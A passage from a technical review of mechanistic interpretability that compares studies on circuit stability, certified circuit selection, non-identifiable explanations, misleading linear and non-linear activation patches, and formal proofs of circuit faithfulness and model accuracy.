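Makou and colleagues studied circuits for rare and common tokens and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their copying task, the model reads five tokens and a target, then ten unrelated tokens, then the first five again, and has to repeat the target. They ran three ACDC searches for each of five frequency conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

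In Pythia-1.4B, the mean overlap was 0.385 for circuits from the same condition and 0.366 for circuits from different conditions. Repeating the search therefore changed the circuit nearly as much as changing the token frequency did. For each condition, only 21% to 27% of this model's edges appeared in all three searches. But across the five models, circuits were on average about as accurate on another search's test prompts as on their own, with ratios between 0.990 and 1.017.

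They also tested the full models directly, by copying the activations at the final position from a prompt in one frequency band into a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output matched the source prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. This rate was within half a percentage point of the rate when both prompts came from the same band.

Circuits sometimes transferred better in one direction than the other. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from rarer tokens were right on 92.1% of prompts with more common tokens, but circuits from more common tokens were right on only 71.7% of prompts with rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-token circuits having more edges. On subject–verb agreement, where the rare-token circuits were not consistently larger, the difference reversed in four of the five models.

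*CircuitSteer* (2026) gives another example of different edges with similar effects. Its method converts a circuit into steering vectors, which are added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Two resamples of the data for Gemma-2-2B gave circuits with an overlap of 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy. The steering vectors were nearly parallel, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, and changed the behaviour by similar amounts. This is weaker evidence that the circuits are equivalent, because the vectors average over many features and would change little even if some of the differing edges mattered.

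#### What divides the two readings

Wu and colleagues treat low overlap between circuits as evidence that a model computes the answer in different ways. The copying experiments show that this inference is unreliable, because circuits that share few edges can be interchangeable. The inference may still hold for templates, because a new template changes the order and position of words, which could require different attention heads, whereas a rarer token leaves both unchanged.

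The near-zero overlap between the two groups of templates is also much lower than any overlap Makou and colleagues found between frequency conditions. Their control experiment, with transformers that had learned two separate rules, is a better comparison. The mean overlap was 0.79 between circuits from repeated searches on one rule and 0.21 between circuits from different rules. Adding the edges specific to one rule did not improve accuracy on the other.

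The same transfer test could settle whether the model uses separate algorithms for different templates. A researcher would run the circuit found on one group of templates on prompts from the other group, keeping only the selected edges. Wu and colleagues report one case of this general kind, in which a circuit that should have encouraged plural verbs on a new prompt encouraged singular ones. One failure is not enough to establish separate algorithms, and so far their evidence mainly shows that the search selects different edges for different templates.

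Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping the edges that most of them select. In their four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five frequency conditions were nearly as accurate as a full circuit.

### Certifying the selection

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn this kind of voting into a guarantee about changes to the dataset. Their procedure works with any algorithm that finds circuits:

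1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability p and run the algorithm on the rest. Repeat this 1,000 times.
2. For each component, estimate the inclusion probability, which is the chance that the algorithm selects it from a random subset.
3. Include the component if this probability is above a threshold τ, such as 0.95, and exclude it if the probability is below 1 − τ. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the circuit.

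A correction for multiple tests keeps the chance of any error from the random subsets at 0.1%. The approach is called randomised smoothing, and it comes from research on classifiers that resist small changes to their inputs. Here the changes are edits to the dataset, meaning that someone inserts, deletes or replaces an example. The certificate covers up to r edits, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

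Suppose someone replaces r examples. With probability pʳ, the random deletion removes all of them, and the algorithm receives the same subset as before. The edits can therefore lower an inclusion probability by at most 1 − pʳ. A component that starts above τ stays above one half if τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least 0.5, which rearranges to the formula. With τ = 0.95, the largest r that satisfies this is 1 when p = 0.6 and 59 when p = 0.99.

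The published theorem states that the decision itself stays the same, which is more than this argument shows, because a probability above one half can still be below τ. Suppose the algorithm selects a component whenever at least one of six particular images survives deletion. With p = 0.6, the inclusion probability is 1 − 0.6⁶ = 0.953, which is above τ, so the component is in the circuit. If someone removes one of the six images, the probability falls to 1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.922, which is below τ. The procedure then abstains and the component drops out of the circuit, even though r is 1. The proof guarantees only that a majority vote would still include it.

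#### Results and limits

Anani and colleagues tested the procedure on image classifiers and GPT-2 small. For the image classifiers, they used 50 pictures of each class to find a circuit for that class. The table gives each circuit's accuracy at its best size and, in brackets, the share of components or edges it keeps. ImageNet-A is a set of photographs that standard classifiers misclassify.

| Test | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
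|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |
| IOI | 100% | 100% (30%) | 100% (13%) |
| Greater-than | 100% | 100% (4%) | 100% (1%) |

On images, a majority vote over the same 1,000 runs did better than a single run but worse than the stricter threshold, so averaging accounts for only part of the improvement.

Across 40 repetitions of the procedure on each of 100 image classes, the mean overlap was 0.973. Every repetition used the same images and changed only the random deletions, so this figure is not comparable with the 0.561 from the bootstrap. The certificates for images cover one edit to a set of 50, while a new sample would replace all 50.

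The certificates for language cover between 8 and 59 edits to a set of 100 prompts, but some of them rely on extreme deletion rates. The deletion rate p was 0.99 for greater-than and a harder version of IOI, so the average subset contains one prompt and 37% of subsets contain none. At every threshold used, an edge can qualify only if the algorithm also selects it from most of the empty subsets. These certificates therefore depend on how the software handles a search with no data.

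For image classifiers, 1,000 runs take only about 2.4 times as long as one, because the program can compute each image's scores once and reuse them. ACDC can't reuse scores this way, because each edge it removes affects the next measurement. The 75 circuits that Makou and colleagues found with ACDC took about 736 GPU-hours, or about ten hours each, so 1,000 runs for a single circuit would take about 10,000 GPU-hours.

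Certifying that a circuit is stable gives no evidence that it is faithful. An algorithm that ignored the data and always returned the same ten edges would have inclusion probabilities of 0 and 1, so the procedure would certify its circuit. A gradient method with a systematic error could also select the same wrong edges from nearly every subset. A faithful circuit would reproduce the network's mistakes, but on ImageNet-A the full classifier is right on 7% of images and the certified circuits on 94%, so the two must disagree on at least 87% of them. The accuracy test also uses only images of the circuit's own class, so a circuit for the crocodile class would score 100% if it labelled every image a crocodile.

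## What an accurate estimate still leaves open

The addition network has a million ordered pairs of inputs, so a researcher could run them all and learn its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) with no sampling error. Even a score of 1 would not prove that the network adds x and y first, because another algorithm might score the same. Statisticians call this a problem of identification, as opposed to estimation. If every measurement gives only the sum of two numbers, more data makes the estimate of the sum more precise but never reveals either number. Similarly, intervention scores identify a mechanism only if no rival mechanism would produce the same scores. For example, identification can fail when single-component patching misses interactions.

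### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that pass the standard tests in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways, such as "(x or y) and not (x and y)" or "(x and not y) or (y and not x)". An explanation must state which of these the network uses and which neurons compute each part.

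They searched in two directions:

- Starting from circuits, they tried every subset of neurons and connections and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly alone. They then listed every way of reading each circuit's neurons as logic gates that fitted the activations. There were 536 readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.
- Starting from algorithms, they took two ways of computing XOR and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate values. Both algorithms reached an IIA of 1, with 159 different placements between them.

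Among networks with at least one valid explanation, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700, as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced these numbers. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Joining any of these to the complete earlier layers gives a valid circuit for the whole network.

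These counts overstate the practical problem. A circuit with one useless neuron added counts as a new circuit, and XOR has only four inputs apart from noise, so the activations rule out few interpretations. But the two algorithms also got a perfect score on a test with interventions, and a larger sample cannot improve on that. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also points out that an exact match under interventions does not show where the network represents each variable.

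Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. A pragmatist can accept any explanation that lets people predict and control the network's behaviour, even if it is not unique. Others might want stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to cover all of the network's states, with a justification for anything it leaves out. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest circuit would be enough, since having one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation. A unique explanation may also be unattainable. Classical mechanics, for example, has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which start from different quantities and make identical predictions.

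Choosing between explanations matters less if they all predict the same results. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, developed a way to check this. They start with a set of candidate models that fit the data, find an intervention on which two candidates disagree, run it on the real system, and discard the candidates that predicted the result incorrectly. They repeat this until the remaining models agree on every permitted intervention. If the true model was among the original candidates, all the remaining models correctly predict the result of every permitted intervention.

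They tested this on networks that read three-digit numbers, using images in which ink colour tracked the size of the digit. On these images, a network that reads shapes looks the same as one that reads colours. An average of 13.6 edits per image was enough to certify what each network perceived. But when a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, some certificates were invalid with no visible sign. Twenty extra random interventions exposed 69% of these, so a few such checks are worth running even after the candidates agree.

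### Maps that do the algorithm's work

In the XOR search, each variable had to occupy a group of neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) also allows rotations, and the general definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map between the activations and a new set of variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on this map, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for it. The theorem has five assumptions:

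- The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite, as strings of text do.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The activations differ for every input, so they identify which input the network received. A flexible enough map can use this information to compute what the algorithm would output after a swap, then produce activations that lead to that output. The network's output then matches the algorithm's because of the map, regardless of what the network normally does.

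Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. Their algorithm for IOI stores whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA and chooses the answer accordingly. With an eight-layer non-linear map, the IIA was close to 1 for a Pythia model with 410 million parameters at every stage of training, including at random initialisation, when the model cannot do the task and so does not meet the theorem's last assumption. With a linear map, the IIA came close to 1 only once the model was fully trained.

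The non-linear maps worked on held-out sentences but failed when the test sentences contained names absent from the training data. Testing on held-out pairs with familiar names can therefore fail to detect this kind of overfitting.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem. In their view, a network that matches an algorithm under some map implements it in a minimal sense, since the map lets a researcher control the network in the algorithm's terms. They argue that such a match may still explain very little, because researchers usually want to predict what a network will do on untested inputs or after further training, and a map tailored to known inputs doesn't help with that.

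A child may be able to tell whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether both pairs have the same relation. If the child uses a general variable for "the second pair match", the same ability should extend to a pair of arrows. This prediction holds only if the child's own processing sets that variable correctly for arrows. If the variable exists only under an elaborate map, there is no reason to expect this.

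This is an argument for allowing only maps that resemble how the network uses its own activations. Linear maps are a plausible choice because later layers can easily use linearly encoded information. Geiger and colleagues cite an experiment in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict a model's behaviour on unusual versions of a task. They expect the right restriction to vary between systems and tasks. Sutter and colleagues also recommend deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear encoding. Neither group has a rule for how complex a map may be.

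### When a linear patch creates a pathway

Linear maps can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies a number x through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x) and y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Unit h₃ carries the number. Unit h₁ is disconnected, because the output does not depend on it. Unit h₂ is dormant, meaning it could change the output but is always 0 on real inputs.

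For a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Their difference along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected and dormant units, is 4/√2. Patching along this direction therefore adds (2, 2, 0) to the base activations and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced the 1 with 5. But h₃ is still 1, and the output changed only because the variation in h₁ activated h₂, which plays no part in the normal computation.

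Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to find two directions that encode which name comes first in an IOI sentence, one among the neurons of layer 8 and one in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| Patch | Neurons of layer 8 | Residual stream |
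|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Patching one direction in the neurons had a large effect, although replacing all the activations slightly helped the model. Most of the effect disappeared when the part of the direction disconnected from the output was removed, as one would expect if the patch had opened a dormant pathway. In the residual stream, the direction worked almost as well without its disconnected part. Neuron layers have plenty of room for such directions, since at least three quarters of the dimensions in this layer are disconnected from the output.

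#### The published reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations also vary in directions that later layers ignore, so even a faithful direction will usually have a disconnected part. In the three-unit network, the direction (0, 0, 1), which picks out h₃, is the sum of a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching with the connected part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test in the table's last row would reject the direction the network uses.

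The connected part in this calculation has a length below 1, but Makelov and colleagues define a patch using a direction of length 1. After the connected part is rescaled to length 1, the patched activations are (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the direction passes the test. (Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but this result weakens it.) The misleading direction also passes, because this network has only one connected direction. The toy example therefore can't show whether the test distinguishes good directions from bad ones.

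Wu and colleagues also point out that the direction in the neurons changed GPT-2's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, and they regard this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues consider the logit difference more informative than this rate, because several components share the task and one can matter without changing the answer on its own.

The contrast between −8% and 46.7% does not depend on how this dispute is settled. The effect of the learned direction is a poor measure of what the layer contributes in a normal run. This is a serious flaw for describing how the model normally works, but a less serious one for controlling it.

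#### Linking two unrelated directions

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that a misleading patch can link any direction that separates the inputs to any direction that changes the output, even if the network never connects them. The patch does not require a dormant or disconnected direction.

Suppose a model adds two-digit numbers, and one activation, d, is 1 when the units digits carry and 0 otherwise, but the model does not use d to add. Another activation, s, is normally 0, and later layers add it to the answer. A linear map can define a variable that changes d while keeping s − 10d constant. For 27 + 64, d is 1 and s is 0, so the constant is −10. Setting d to 0 then changes s to −10, and the answer falls from 91 to 81. An algorithm with a "carry" variable predicts the same result, and the swap matches the algorithm's prediction for every other pair of inputs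 too.

Sutter and colleagues found a similar case in Llama-3.1-8B. Rotations could not locate a carry variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map could. Removing the two dimensions the map used lowered accuracy on ordinary addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. Self-repair could have hidden some of the damage, as they acknowledge, but the model apparently depends little on this variable when it adds.

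They also found a map in Pythia-1B under which the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural, a rule that English doesn't have. In both cases, the direction that separated natural inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output. For genuine subject-verb agreement, the two directions could be aligned. Perpendicular directions are therefore a useful warning sign, though the evidence comes from only a few tasks. Sutter and colleagues proved that rotations can also produce this problem, but only under stricter conditions, so restricting maps to rotations reduces the risk without removing it.

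### What a mean of 0.99 can hide

Even with the right mechanism, a mean can conceal where the explanation fails. Here are two simplified models with the same average faithfulness:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on 99% of inputs | 0.99 | 1 |
| Score on the other 1% | 0.99 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Mean if the 1% group grows to 20% of inputs | 0.99 | 0.80 |

An interval of 0.989 to 0.991 would be correct for both models. Over a million inputs, Model B fails completely on 10,000. If these have something in common, such as an unusual sentence structure, the explanation will always be wrong for a user who writes only such sentences. The zero-failure bound limits how common failures can be under the sampled distribution, but not how common they can be among that user's inputs.

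### Guarantees over a region of inputs

A guarantee for every input in a region requires a proof. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply neural network verification, which uses software to prove that no input in a given region violates a stated condition. They prove two properties of circuits:

- Input robustness: for every input within a distance ε of certain examples, the outputs of the circuit and the full network differ by at most δ.
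- Patching robustness: on certain examples, the outputs differ by at most δ for every set of replacement values that inputs from a chosen region can produce.

The input robustness test runs a copy of the circuit alongside the full network on the same input, and a verifier checks whether any input in the region makes their outputs differ by more than δ. A successful proof covers infinitely many inputs. In experiments on image classifiers commonly used in verification research, even tiny changes to an image could make circuits chosen by sampling unfaithful.

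The amount of computation depends partly on how small the circuit has to be, because each attempt to remove components needs a new proof. With 1,000 components, a binary search takes about ten proofs, but it guarantees only that the circuit contains at least one indispensable component. Ensuring that no single component can be removed may take up to about a million proofs. Even then, removing two components together might do no harm.

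Such guarantees don't solve the identification problem. In one example, a network combines six components by XOR, and its output always equals the input x₂. One component outputs x₂, so it matches the network by itself. Two others output x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂, and the XOR of these two outputs is also x₂. These two circuits share no components, yet each matches the network on every input.

#### Compact proofs

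In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. With only 16.8 million possible inputs, they could run every one and compare the resulting accuracy with the bounds from proofs that need less computation.

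The models pay more attention to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4. The cheaper proofs use this structure to avoid running every input, and assume the worst about whatever they leave unexplained. The table gives averages over the 151 models:

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 0.9992 |
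| Check the model's three internal paths separately | 34 million | 0.953 |
| Also use the explanation of what the paths do | 2 million | 0.702 |

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses the proved accuracy to test how accurate an explanation is, and the length of the proof to test how simple it is. A short proof that establishes an accuracy close to the true one is good evidence that the explanation captures what matters.

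The limit applies to mean accuracy over all inputs, which has no sampling error. A proved accuracy of 0.953 still allows the model to fail on 4.7% of inputs, and the proof might not show which ones.

Gross and colleagues identify the build-up of small unexplained errors as the main obstacle to scaling proofs to larger models. Suppose that 100 components each add an error of +0.1 or −0.1 to a logit difference of 3. If the errors are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of 1, so the model is nearly always right. A proof without information about how the errors combine must allow for a total of −10, so it can't guarantee a single correct answer. Sampling measures how the errors actually combine, so it remains practical for language models where such proofs are not.

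### Stating what the interventions can identify

According to Kadu and colleagues, Joshi and colleagues (2026) and Lin and Liu (2026) both ask researchers who make interpretability claims to state what their interventions can identify. Kadu and colleagues add that researchers can work out part of this before they score any output. Once researchers have listed the hypotheses they will consider, the activations that the experiment reaches determine which of those hypotheses it can distinguish.

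Patching the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 small makes the model choose the wrong name on an estimated 74.8% of prompts. Concluding that the model normally uses this direction to track the order of the names also requires assuming that the model encodes the order linearly and that later heads read this direction in ordinary runs. The effect shrinks only slightly when the disconnected part is removed, which supports the second assumption. The patch does not rule out that the model also stores the order elsewhere.
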